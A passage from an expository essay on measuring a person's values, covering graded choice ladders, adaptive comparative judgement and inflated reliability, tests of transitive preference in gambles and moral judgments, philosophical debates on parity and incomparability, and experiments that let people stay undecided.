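The easy questions at the ends show that she understands the choice, and the hard ones in the middle locate the point where her answer changes. In her view, the cameras are about as bad as 60 burglaries a year. This result is measured in burglaries, so it is easier to interpret than a distance whose unit depends on how much her impressions vary. The method also works if she is perfectly consistent. If she always rejects the cameras for 40 burglaries and always accepts them for 60, the turning point is between the two, and the researcher can narrow it down by asking about 45, 50 and 55.

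Each step has to change only the amount. A version in which the cameras prevent every burglary might make Ruth imagine a police state, and she might then reject it even though she accepted the cameras when they prevented fewer burglaries. Good steps are hard to write. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, made 146 seven-step ladders for testing language models and kept only 100 after checking whether each ladder was in the right order.

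Comparisons between values can also mislead when one situation is much more serious than the other. If Ruth would rather tell a friend a white lie about his haircut than abandon him in hospital, we learn very little from this about how she weighs honesty against loyalty in general. Matching severity means comparing a small lie with a small act of disloyalty, and a serious lie with a serious act of disloyalty. This usually makes the answers less reliable, because it brings the alternatives closer together, but the answers then depend more on the values themselves.

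The researcher could match the acts by having judges rate how serious each one is, but judges who care a lot about honesty will rate lies as more serious. Matching by their ratings would then pair each disloyal act with a milder lie, which could cancel out the difference in importance that the researcher wants to measure. It seems better to match the acts on consequences that people can describe without ranking the values, such as how much money someone loses or how long the harm lasts. This still leaves out anything wrong with a lie apart from its consequences.

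The researcher can also sort cases into minor, moderate and serious groups and compare the values within each. If Ruth puts honesty first in minor cases and loyalty first in serious ones, a single distance between honesty and loyalty would be misleading.

### Adaptive pairing

Nobody knows in advance which of Ruth's values are close together. With adaptive pairing, a computer estimates the scores as she answers and then mostly shows her pairs with similar scores, because those choices give the most information about how far apart her values are. Most of the evidence about how well this works comes from education, where judges decide which of two essays is better. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) offers the method as an alternative to marking work whose quality is hard to describe in a mark scheme.

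The usual measure of reliability in this field is the scale separation reliability. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) gives the formula

reliability = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated scores.

The reliability coefficient is supposed to be the share of the variation in the scores that reflects real differences. But it is calculated using the variance of the estimated scores, so anything that stretches those scores can raise it. Suppose the estimated average squared error is 0.6. If the standard deviation of the scores is 1.5, the coefficient is 0.73. If the standard deviation rises to 4.5 and the estimated error stays the same, the coefficient rises to 0.97, although the scores are no more accurate.

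Adaptive pairing can cause this kind of stretching. In simulations for *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) found that adaptive pairing could produce reliability coefficients above 0.8 even from random data.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain how the stretching happens. When two strong essays of almost equal quality are compared, one has to win, and it gets a very high score for beating a strong opponent. The wins and losses would even out after enough comparisons between the two, but each essay typically appears in only ten or twenty comparisons. The same set of results would give the same scores if the pairs had been random, but adaptive pairing makes such misleading sets of results more likely.

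The effect was large in an experiment they reanalysed, which used 150 English essays from an exam for 16-year-olds. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.65 with adaptive pairing, 1.77 with random pairing and 1.52 with all the data combined. The adaptive data alone also gave a higher reliability coefficient than the combined data, despite having fewer than half as many judgments per essay.

Hamilton and Tawn tested several corrections. One treats every essay as if it had won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other essay, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Without a correction, their own estimate of the standard deviation under adaptive pairing was 4.60. A mild version of this correction reduced it to 1.91 and a stronger version to 1.43, while the correction that seems to be most common in the field reduced it only to 3.76. But the stronger version shrank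 the scores from random pairing too much, so the right amount of correction depends on how adaptive the pairing was. Hamilton and Tawn also propose estimating the bias by simulation and removing it. That worked well in their tests, but it requires the exact pairing rule, which wasn't available for the essay experiment.

Because of concerns about inflated reliability, the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and another company, No More Marking, stopped investigating an adaptive system. This may be too cautious, since adaptive pairing gets more information from each judgment. A simple safeguard would be to have Ruth take the whole adaptive test twice, starting from scratch each time, and compare the two sets of scores. If she answers at random, the two sets will be unrelated, even if each has a reliability coefficient above 0.8. The comparison wouldn't show whether both sets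 are stretched, so the researcher should still correct the distances.

A designer who avoids adaptive pairing needs more comparisons, but it isn't clear how many. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, though they recommend a coefficient of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41 per item, based on simulations of how many it takes to estimate the variation in the scores accurately. For ten values, these recommendations amount to 50 and 205 choices. The lower figure may be enough to put Ruth's values in a roughly stable order, but someone measuring the distances between them should probably plan for the higher one.

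## Do a person's choices fit a single ordering?

Scores and distances on a single scale make sense only if a person's values have an underlying order, even if their answers vary. If Ruth chooses honesty over loyalty, loyalty over comfort, and comfort over honesty, that one cycle is only weak evidence that her values have no such order.

### Why one cycle proves little

A person with a perfectly steady order can produce a cycle by chance. Suppose Ruth's three values are half a unit apart, with honesty first and comfort last. She then picks honesty over loyalty 69 percent of the time, loyalty over comfort 69 percent, and honesty over comfort 84 percent. If she answers each question once, on separate occasions, the chance of a cycle in one direction or the other is

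0.69 × 0.69 × 0.16 + 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.84 = 0.16.

Someone who chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, so a single cycle does little to distinguish Ruth from a person with no ordering.

Repeating the questions reduces the role of chance, but Ruth's priorities may really differ between occasions. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an adviser who meets a student three times a week, each time picking whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching. She picks the alumni centre over the library in 20 of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 of 30, so her majority choices form a cycle. On Mondays the alumni centre is closest, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays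 it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. She has a clear order every day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines the days.

Another student's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. No schedule of classrooms could produce these choices, although they look more orderly than the previous ones. The library is closer than the alumni centre at most 10 percent of the time, and the coffee shop is closer than the library at most 10 percent of the time. The alumni centre must therefore be closer than the coffee shop at least 80 percent of the time, but the adviser picks it over the coffee shop only 70 percent of the time.

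To test this fairly, researchers therefore have to specify in advance how the choices of a person with ordered values could vary. They must ask the same person each question many times, with other questions in between so that the person doesn't just repeat a remembered answer. They must then check all the alternatives together and allow for chance, because five alternatives have 20 possible three-way cycles and one may well turn up by accident.

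Counting the cycles doesn't solve the problem, because a single inconsistent answer can create one cycle or many. Suppose Ruth compares ten values in pairs, and all but one of her answers fit a single ordering. Putting her third value above her first creates one cycle, while putting her tenth above her first creates eight, one with each value in between. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain study, object to a numerical "index of intransitivity" because it isn't based on a model of choice.

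### Three standards

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, apply three standards of transitive choice to AI systems. All three suit people too:

- Half the time (the "weak utility model"): there is one order such that, in every pair, the person picks the higher value at least half the time. Ruth meets this standard if she picks honesty over loyalty 70 percent of the time, loyalty over comfort 60 percent and honesty over comfort 80 percent.
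- Nine in ten (the "high certainty model"): there is one order such that, in every pair, the person picks the higher value at least 90 percent of the time. Shares of 95, 92 and 97 percent for the same three pairs would meet it.
- Mixture (the "general random utility model"): the person has several orders and follows one of them at each choice. Suppose Ruth's order is honesty, loyalty, comfort 60 percent of the time and comfort, honesty, loyalty the other 40 percent. She then picks honesty over loyalty every time, and picks loyalty over comfort and honesty over comfort 60 percent of the time each.

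The half-the-time and nine-in-ten standards treat every departure from the order as an error. The mixture standard treats it as a change in the person's priorities, like the adviser's change of classroom. For three values, the shares meet the mixture standard if

0 ≤ P(honesty over loyalty) + P(loyalty over comfort) − P(honesty over comfort) ≤ 1.

The upper limit comes from the same reasoning as the 80 percent for the second adviser, and the lower limit comes from applying that reasoning to the reverse order. With more than five alternatives, checking every set of three against these limits is no longer enough. The researcher has to find out whether some weighted average of all possible orders would produce the observed shares, and seven alternatives have 5,040 possible orders.

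| Honesty over loyalty | Loyalty over comfort | Honesty over comfort | Half the time | Nine in ten | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 84% | 93% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 95% | 92% | 97% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | No | Yes |

The 69, 84 and 93 percent are the shares that Case V turned into distances of 0.5 and 1 between Ruth's values. The last two rows, which Wasson and colleagues use as examples, show that someone can meet either the half-the-time standard or the mixture standard without meeting the other. If Ruth always picks honesty over loyalty and loyalty over comfort, every order she follows must put honesty above comfort, so she should pick honesty over comfort every time. A share of 50 percent therefore rules out a mixture, but it still fits a single order under the half-the-time standard, which allows any amount of error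 up to 50 percent.

With 60, 60 and 40 percent, her majority choices form a cycle, so no single order fits. But a mixture of four orders does:

| Order | Share of occasions |
|---|---|
| Honesty, loyalty, comfort | 40% |
| Loyalty, comfort, honesty | 20% |
| Comfort, honesty, loyalty | 20% |
| Comfort, loyalty, honesty | 20% |

Honesty ranks above loyalty in 60 percent of cases and loyalty ranks above comfort in 60 percent, but honesty ranks above comfort in only 40 percent.

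Someone who answers every question by tossing a coin will choose each option close to 50 percent of the time over enough repetitions, and shares of exactly 50 percent meet both the half-the-time and the mixture standard. So meeting these standards shows only that a person's choices give no reason to reject a single ordering, not that the person has one.

### Jacoby's political values

Jacoby applied something close to the half-the-time standard in his 2006 survey. He showed people five political values, three at a time, on ten screens, so that every pair was compared three times. The value a person chose in at least two of the three comparisons won the pair. He then counted how many of the other four values each one beat, so that any cycle would produce a tie.

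Of the 812 people who completed all ten screens, 69.6 percent had transitive majority choices. People answered more consistently in the 2005 survey, where 93 percent gave the same answer all three times for at least half of the pairs, and almost 88 percent had transitive majority choices.

Most of the cycles found in 30 percent of the people surveyed in 2006 may be due to chance. Their consistency was about what we would expect from people whose five values are evenly spaced, half a unit apart. If someone like that has one steady order and makes independent errors, their majority choices will be transitive only about 74 percent of the time. Those choices will match their true order exactly only about 28 percent of the time, so even a transitive result may not show a person's true order.

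These estimates treat the comparisons as independent, but comparisons from overlapping screens aren't. The two marks on a screen rank all three values, so the answers on one screen can't form a cycle. One careless click can also affect more than one pair. If a person marked every screen at random, the majority choices among any given three values would form a cycle about 19 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if the comparisons were independent. The design therefore makes people's choices look somewhat more orderly than separate questions about each pair would.

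After the election, 652 people also ranked the five values directly, by picking the most important one, then the most important of the rest, and so on. The median correlation between a person's ranking and their earlier choices was 0.70. Two rankings of five values have this correlation if they differ only because one value has moved up two places, such as from third to first. The correlation was at least 0.90 for 29 percent of people, including 9 percent whose ranking matched their choices perfectly. But it was negative for about 12 percent, including six people whose ranking was almost the reverse of their choices.

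Some people may have changed their minds in the weeks between. Those whose position on a liberal–conservative scale moved more tended to have a worse match, but the relationship was very weak (a correlation of −0.12). Jacoby thinks measurement error is a more likely explanation for the negative correlations. A few people might also have confused "most important" with "least important", which would reverse their order.

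Jacoby concludes that a simple ranking represents most people's value choices quite accurately. The rankings also predicted politics at least as well as the choices did, accounting for 34.5 percent of the variation in party identification, compared with 22.6 percent for the choices, and 35.9 percent of the variation in ideology, compared with 33.4 percent. These results support using the shorter ranking questionnaire to study large groups, but less so to measure one person's order, because many individual matches were poor.

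### Tversky's gambles and the later reanalyses

The best-known evidence that people's choices can be intransitive comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles in which a higher chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In 2007 dollars, they ranged in equal steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. The chances in neighbouring gambles are so similar that a person may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. The difference in chances between the two extremes is harder to ignore, so the same person may choose the smaller prize there. Someone who follows this rule will choose in a cycle every time, without making any errors.

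Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to make intransitive choices. Each chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. He treated the gamble a person picked more often in each pair as the preferred one, and found that some people's preferences formed cycles.

According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution. With the right one, only one of his violations was significant. Few researchers noticed, and at least 110 later studies reported that Tversky had demonstrated violations of transitivity or rational choice. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods and agreed with Tversky, but the models they compared didn't include mixtures of orders.

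Regenwetter and colleagues tested the mixture standard on the same data. Six of the eight participants had shares that violated it, but only one violated it by more than chance could easily explain. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles: updated versions of Tversky's, one with equal average winnings, and one with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. Only one student violated the standard significantly, and did so in both cash sets.

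A test that rarely finds violations may be too weak to detect them. To check this, the researchers simulated data from 1,000 sets of probabilities that break the mixture standard, and their test detected the violation in 77 percent of the sets. They drew these sets at random from all the possibilities, so many probably break the standard by a wide margin. The test would presumably miss mild violations more often.

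Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the test also assumes a person draws an order at random for each choice. People may instead keep the same priorities for a whole session. And because the test uses only the shares, it can miss someone who is always intransitive. Suppose that on half of days Ruth picks honesty over loyalty, loyalty over comfort and comfort over honesty, and on the other days she makes the opposite three choices. Each of her shares is 50 percent, which meets the mixture standard, although her choices don't fit an order on any day. A researcher would have to look at each day's answers together to notice this.

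Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain the same data, but they prefer the simpler account, in which everyone has an ordering at each moment. That seems reasonable for most people, but some may still use the kind of rule Tversky had in mind. His gambles were much better suited to revealing such a rule than a list of values would be.

### Moral judgments

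*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) applied the same standards more directly to values, testing whether people's moral preferences are transitive. The alternatives were violations of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A typical question of this kind asks whether it is morally worse for a boy to throw rocks at cows or for a student to copy a classmate's answers.

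All 28 participants made choices consistent with both the half-the-time standard and the mixture standard. The nine-in-ten standard did poorly. The evidence favoured the mixture standard over the other two, which suggests that people's moral preferences are uncertain but transitive at each moment. In *Testing transitivity using inequality-constrained inference*, Huang (2024) likewise concludes that people's moral preferences largely satisfy transitivity, but this isn't independent support, because Huang also worked on the 28-person study.

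The result is evidence against the idea that people's moral judgments are chaotic. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and only 0.24 percent of the possible patterns of majority choice are transitive, so people with firm but disorganised opinions would almost certainly have failed the half-the-time standard. But the nine-in-ten standard fit poorly, so a single ranking would leave out much of what these people did. If Ruth puts fairness above loyalty in 60 percent of her choices, a ranking records only that fairness comes first.

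According to Wasson and colleagues, most participants treated physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. This may be partly because the physical-harm stories were more serious. In the set that Wasson and colleagues used for AI systems, people had rated the physical-harm stories as more serious than the disloyalty stories at every level of severity. If the stories in the human study were similar, someone who cared equally about both principles could still have judged physical harm to be worse.

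### When pooling creates or hides an order

Researchers often average choices across people before looking for an order, but the average can have an order when none of the people do, or lack one when they all do. The table shows an example of each, with Clara's and Dan's figures taken from Wasson and colleagues.

| | Honesty over loyalty | Loyalty over comfort | Honesty over comfort | Majority choices |
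|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Ben | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle |
| Ann and Ben's average | 65% | 65% | 65% | Honesty, loyalty, comfort |
| Clara | 90% | 60% | 90% | Honesty, loyalty, comfort |
| Dan | 20% | 90% | 0% | Loyalty, comfort, honesty |
| Clara and Dan's average | 55% | 75% | 45% | Cycle |

Ann and Ben both fail the half-the-time standard and the mixture standard, but their average meets both because their cycles run in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Clara and Dan each have an order, but their average fails the half-the-time standard. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for majority voting in 1785, and the adviser with three classrooms produced it by herself.

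Under the mixture standard, pooling people's choices can hide a violation but cannot create one. If Clara and Dan each follow a mixture of orders, their average is also a mixture of orders, so it meets the standard. A clear violation in pooled data therefore means that at least one person violated the standard, but when pooled data meet it, we still can't tell whether any individual does. This weakens another of Regenwetter and colleagues' results. They tested 107 sets of data pooled across participants and found only four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce, but some of those sets could still contain many people like Ann and Ben.

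Pooling one person's answers across different questions carries the same risk. Wasson and colleagues found that, for most of the language models they tested, averaging across stories produced an order that didn't match the model's choices in any single set of stories. They cite *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* as an example of research on people that also combines answers. If a participant's priorities formed one cycle for mild violations and the opposite cycle for serious ones, the combined shares could still meet the mixture standard. Testing each pair of stories separately would avoid this, but the participant would have to judge the same two stories repeatedly and would soon remember their earlier answers.

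## What does a forced choice record when a person is undecided?

Suppose Ruth is choosing between investment banking and interior design, two careers that Chang compares in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* A researcher asks her on many days which she would choose, and she picks each half the time. A Thurstone or Bradley–Terry scale then puts the two careers at the same point, just as it would if she considered them equally good. But an even split can have at least five causes, and the choices look the same for all of them.

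### Five causes of an even split

Ruth might be indifferent, meaning that both careers would suit her equally well and she would be happy to let a coin decide. To check this, the researcher can make one option slightly better, such as by adding $500 a year to the banking salary. If Ruth is indifferent, even this small sum should lead her to choose banking.

A person might be undecided because she doesn't know the facts. Suppose she wants whichever of two jobs has shorter hours, but she doesn't know which one that is, and her guess changes from day to day. The researcher can tell her the hours and ask again. If she then picks the same job every time, her earlier choices varied because she didn't know the hours, not because of her values.

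She might be uncertain about her own values. She knows the hours and the pay, but she has never had much money and can't tell how much she would care about it. More facts about the jobs won't help her. The researcher could ask how sure she is of each answer, and ask again after she has spent some time in a well-paid job.

Two of Ruth's values might conflict. A job in banking would let her support her parents, but design is the work she loves, and her answer depends on which of these she thought about last. Jacoby's model of value choices can't distinguish this from indifference, because it gives the two values equal importance in both cases. It would help to ask Ruth what she would lose by turning each job down. If she is torn, she will say that she would lose a lot either way, and if she is indifferent, she will say that the other job would make up for it.

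Finally, the careers might be incomparable for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) entry calls options incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other, as with studying to become a lawyer or a philosopher. In that case, Ruth knows the facts, has thought carefully, and still denies that either career is better or that they are equally good. The extra $500 won't settle the matter, although she would rather have banking with the money than without it.

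These causes can occur together, and the $500 could also fail to sway someone who is torn or doesn't know the hours. The $500 is therefore best tried last, after Ruth has been given the facts and time to think.

### The small-improvement argument

The test with the $500 comes from an argument that *Parity of Value* (2007) sets out with Mozart and Michelangelo, compared for creative genius. For Ruth's careers it goes like this:

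1. Banking is neither better nor worse than design.
2. Banking with an extra $500 is better than banking without it.
3. Banking with an extra $500 is not better than design.
4. If banking and design were equally good, anything better than banking would also be better than design.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that banking and design are not equally good. Together with premise 1, this means that none of the three usual relations holds between them. The argument is about which career is better, but the same reasoning applies to which one Ruth prefers.

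Premise 2 is hard to deny. Premise 4 seems to be part of what "equally good" means, just as anything longer than one of two equally long rods is also longer than the other. Premises 1 and 3 are more open to doubt because they rely on how the careers seem to someone comparing them.

Suppose Ruth faces each choice many times and picks the better-paid banking job over the ordinary one 98 percent of the time, the ordinary one over the design job 50 percent, and the better-paid one over the design job only 52 percent. Under Case V, the last figure should also be 98 percent, so her choices don't fit a single scale on which every pair is equally hard to compare.

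But they do fit a scale on which the two careers are exactly equal but hard to compare. Suppose the $500 is worth one unit. Si's models divide each difference in value by the difficulty of the comparison. If the difficulty is 0.5 for two nearly identical banking jobs and 20 for banking against design, the model predicts that Ruth will choose the option with the $500 added 98 percent of the time in the first case and 52 percent in the second. The researcher would need about 2,400 choices to tell 52 percent from 50 at the usual level of confidence. Repeated choices are therefore unlikely to show whether premise 3 is true or Ruth just finds the comparison hard.

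### Parity

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the small-improvement argument and proposes a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Two careers on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls things "incomparable" only when none of the four relations holds between them.

She uses her "chaining argument" to show that hard cases are comparable. She starts with a design career so dismal that banking is clearly better, which means the two are comparable. She then improves the design career in tiny steps until it becomes the one Ruth could actually have. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, banking must be comparable to that career too.

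Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. If "comparable" is vague in the same way, a series of steps that each seem to preserve comparability can lead from a comparable pair to an incomparable one. This seems to me a serious problem for the chaining argument, but it doesn't affect the small-improvement argument. The careers might therefore still be incomparable even if they aren't on a par.

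Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, reject both possibilities. They argue that every comparative expression in natural language follows the same rule. For "better", the rule is that one of two things must be at least as good as the other, provided that each is at least as good as itself. If they are right, premises 1 and 3 can't both be true. Some of their arguments rely on the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) respond to those arguments in *In defense of value incomparability*.

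### Vagueness

John Broome gives a rival explanation in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection on incommensurability. He compares "better" with "redder". Some purples are definitely less red than a certain orange and some reds are definitely redder, but there is no definite answer for the colours in between. In the same way, it may be vague whether banking is better than design. If so, premises 1 and 3 are not definitely true, and the argument fails.

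Broome once supported this view with a rule he called the collapsing principle. If A is definitely not better than B, but it isn't definite that B is not better than A, then B is definitely better than A. Suppose that as the banking salary gradually rises, it passes through a range where it is definite that neither career is better and that they are not equal. If the upper border of this range were vague, then just above it, it would be vague whether banking is better but still definite that design is not. The principle implies that banking would then be definitely better, so the border can't be vague. Since any such border surely would be vague, there is no such range.

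Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. In one of Elson's examples, a traveller prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, but otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. It is therefore definitely false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, which would be right only if France were definitely large. Broome thinks such cases are contrived and that the principle may hold in ordinary ones, but he no longer rests his argument on it.

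Instead he relies mainly on a puzzle about two choices in a row. On Monday, Ruth turns down banking with the extra $500 and chooses design. On Tuesday, the bank offers her the job without the $500, and she takes it. She ends up with a worse job than one she could have had, although neither choice looked wrong. (Broome's own example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving occupied France to join the Free French. The student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain one day and accepts a more dangerous one the next.)

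If "better" is vague, one of the two choices was definitely a mistake, although there may be no answer to which one. Any way of making the word precise either ranks better-paid banking above design or doesn't. If it does, choosing design on Monday was wrong. If it doesn't, design is at least as good as better-paid banking and therefore better than ordinary banking, so choosing ordinary banking on Tuesday was wrong.

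Chang instead concludes from the same kind of case that hard choices rationally permit people to change direction like this, even if they lose something by it. The disagreement affects how we interpret tests of transitivity, because Ruth's choices and her preference for the extra $500 together form a cycle. The cycle contains a mistake on Broome's view, but may not on Chang's. Under the mixture standard, the cycle need not count as a violation either, since Ruth's preference order may have changed overnight.

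Chang's main objection to the vagueness account is that we can settle vague questions by decree. If we stipulate that anyone with fewer than a thousand hairs is bald, that settles whether a man with 900 is bald. But if we stipulate that banking is better than design, Ruth still has to work out which career to choose. The two cases do differ, but perhaps only because more depends on "better" than on "bald". For example, if a club gave free hats to bald men, people would still argue about who deserved one after we had stipulated who counts as bald.

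### Ignorance

Another, simpler reply to the small-improvement argument is that either one career is better or they are exactly equal, and Ruth doesn't know which. On this account, premises 1 and 3 only describe what she can tell. She might be wrong about premise 3, just as someone comparing two distant towers might not notice that one is a centimetre taller.

The reply is convincing when Ruth still has something to find out, but less so if she has spent ten years in each career, knows all the facts and still can't rank them. A defender could say that the answer exists but nobody can discover it. That is possible if the question is which career is better, but harder to accept if the question is which one Ruth prefers, because a preference that never shows up in her choices, feelings or considered judgments would explain nothing about her.

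### What happens to the scale

These accounts disagree about what a number for each career would represent.

| Account | What the scale should show | What further questions could do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The same point for both careers | Confirm that the points match |
| Ignorance | An exact point for each, not yet known | Narrow the error |
| Vagueness | A blurred point, made up of many exact points that are all acceptable | Show how wide the blur is, but not remove it |
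| Parity | A range for each career, or several orders at once | Show which improvements are large enough to matter |
| No relation at all | No number that covers both | Show where the gaps are |

*Incommensurability and Vagueness* explains the last row. If neither of two items is better than the other and they are not equally good, numbers cannot place both in a single order, so even an ordinal scale cannot represent them.

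Parity is difficult to represent with ranges, although they look like a natural way to do it. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang, 2005) responds to the philosopher Joshua Gert's proposal that one item is better than another only if its whole range is higher. Suppose ordinary banking runs from 4 to 8 and design from 5 to 7. To be better than ordinary banking, the better-paid job would need a range that starts above 8. It would then also be better than design, which premise 3 denies.

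Chang shows that, given some reasonable assumptions, only one rule for ranges allows parity. Under that rule, one item is better than another if both ends of its range are at least as high as the other's and the ranges aren't identical. Two items are on a par if one range extends beyond the other at both ends. The rule fits Ruth's case. If better-paid banking ranges from 4.1 to 8.1, it is better than ordinary banking, and both are on a par with design.

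Chang doubts this rule too. In her example, three fruit juices are on a par for taste. Suppose apple runs from 1 to 9, orange from 2 to 8 and pineapple from 3 to 7. Any drink that is better than both apple and pineapple must start no lower than 3 and reach at least 9, so it must also be better than orange. But a cocktail of apple and pineapple could be better than either juice alone without being better than orange juice, which tastes quite different. The same could be true of the other two cocktails, in which case no choice of ranges would work. A researcher could instead keep several complete orders and call one drink better only if it is higher in all of them. Three orders are enough for the juices and their cocktails, but each drink's value can then no longer be recorded as a single number or even a pair of numbers.

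### Experiments that let people stay undecided

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The questions gave each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group had to choose a patient in all 15 questions, while the other could also choose to flip a coin.

| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
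|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | Not offered |
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

If people flip a coin only when two patients seem equally deserving, dividing the coin flips evenly between the patients should give the same result as forcing a choice. But the more popular patients got 83 percent of the votes when people had to choose, and 77 percent in the second group with the flips divided evenly. Ignoring the flips gives them 89 percent, which doesn't match either. Both differences from 83 percent were statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker if the test treated each person's 15 answers as independent.

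The second group would match the first only if about 71 percent of the coin flips went to the more popular patient. Many people who would rather flip a coin therefore seem to lean toward one patient.

In a larger study, each person compared 40 pairs of patients, and 106 people chose to flip a coin at least once. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations to each person's answers. The most successful simple explanation was that people flip when the patients' claims are close, which fitted 29 people best. Another 22 were best described as flipping when both patients have strong claims. A neural network fitted 30 people best, but it predicted new answers badly and doesn't explain why anyone was undecided.

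The conflict model was not the best explanation of anyone's answers, but it was a very strict version of the idea, because it assumed that people flip a coin unless one patient is sufficiently better on all three features. Each model was also fitted to only 20 answers per person, so it would be risky to tell any one person why they were undecided.

People may also choose a coin flip for reasons other than indecision. Someone may be sure that a lottery is the fairest way to treat two patients, or may not want to be responsible for the result. Since no real kidney depended on the answers, people had little to lose by avoiding the choice.

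*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment with real rewards. People start with some money and choose one or more items from each menu, knowing that one menu, picked at random, will count. Anyone who chose every item on that menu gets one of them at random and keeps all the money. People with a favourite risk not getting it if they choose everything, while indifferent people lose nothing. But indifferent people would be just as happy naming a single item, so the experiment may fail to identify some of them.

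Researchers have also looked for missing preferences by asking the same question in two ways, as a choice and as a matching task. In matching, people fill in a missing figure, such as a price, that would make two alternatives equally good, and the researcher infers which one they prefer at the actual figure. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reports an experiment in which 48 percent of 104 people chose one alternative, but only 12 percent of 170 favoured it in the matching task. The paper interprets such differences as a sign that people have no clear preference between some alternatives.

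That may be true, but the two percentages don't establish it. If everyone slightly prefers the other alternative and makes more errors when choosing than when matching, the same steady preference could produce both 48 and 12 percent. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, examined this possibility for gambles, using 747 experiments that compared choices with valuations (a broader category that includes matching). Even under their strictest assumptions about error and differences between people, the group percentages were compatible with stable preferences in 80 to 90 percent of the experiments. But when they compared the same people's choices and valuations, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 datasets. These rejections could also mean that the errors weren't normally distributed, as they had assumed.

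### Should researchers force a choice?

The best reason to force a choice is that people often lean towards one alternative even when they would rather not decide. In the first kidney study, people chose to flip a coin in 30 percent of their answers when they had that option, and counting each of those answers as half a vote for each alternative would have hidden most of their preference. People are especially tempted to avoid deciding moral questions, because they may want someone or something else to take responsibility. Forcing a choice also produces a complete set of answers, which simplifies the mathematics.

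But a forced choice can make a slight leaning look like a strong preference. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. Case V bases distance on how much people's choices agree, so it would put the two patients far apart even though most people were willing to leave the decision to chance.

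Forcing a choice can change which alternative wins. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, sixteen voters who must choose prefer X to Y by ten to six. When they can also say they are undecided, four choose X, five choose Y, and seven are undecided. Y now wins if we ignore the undecided voters or split them evenly, but X still wins if we count the choices they make when forced. Which result is fairer depends on why they were undecided.

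*A short dialogue on comparability of values* raises the more basic objection that we can ask people to choose between any two things, even if the question makes no sense. Someone who has to say whether a mile is heavier than an hour will pick one without having any opinion about which is heavier. Ruth's case is different because she will have to live with the career she picks, and we can test whether her answers respond to changes in the career options. If doubling the banking salary made no difference to how often she chose banking, we would have reason to doubt that her answers meant anything.

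A two-step question keeps most of the benefits of both formats. The researcher first lets Ruth choose banking, design, "equally good" or "I can't say". If she picks either of the last two, the researcher asks which career she would take if she had to. She can't avoid the question, and her second answer reveals a slight leaning without making it look like a firm preference. "Equally good" and "I can't say" should be separate options because they lead to different predictions. If she says the careers are equally good, an extra $500 for one of them should decide the matter, and the researcher can offer it to test her answer.

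## How much do measured values change with time, wording and method?

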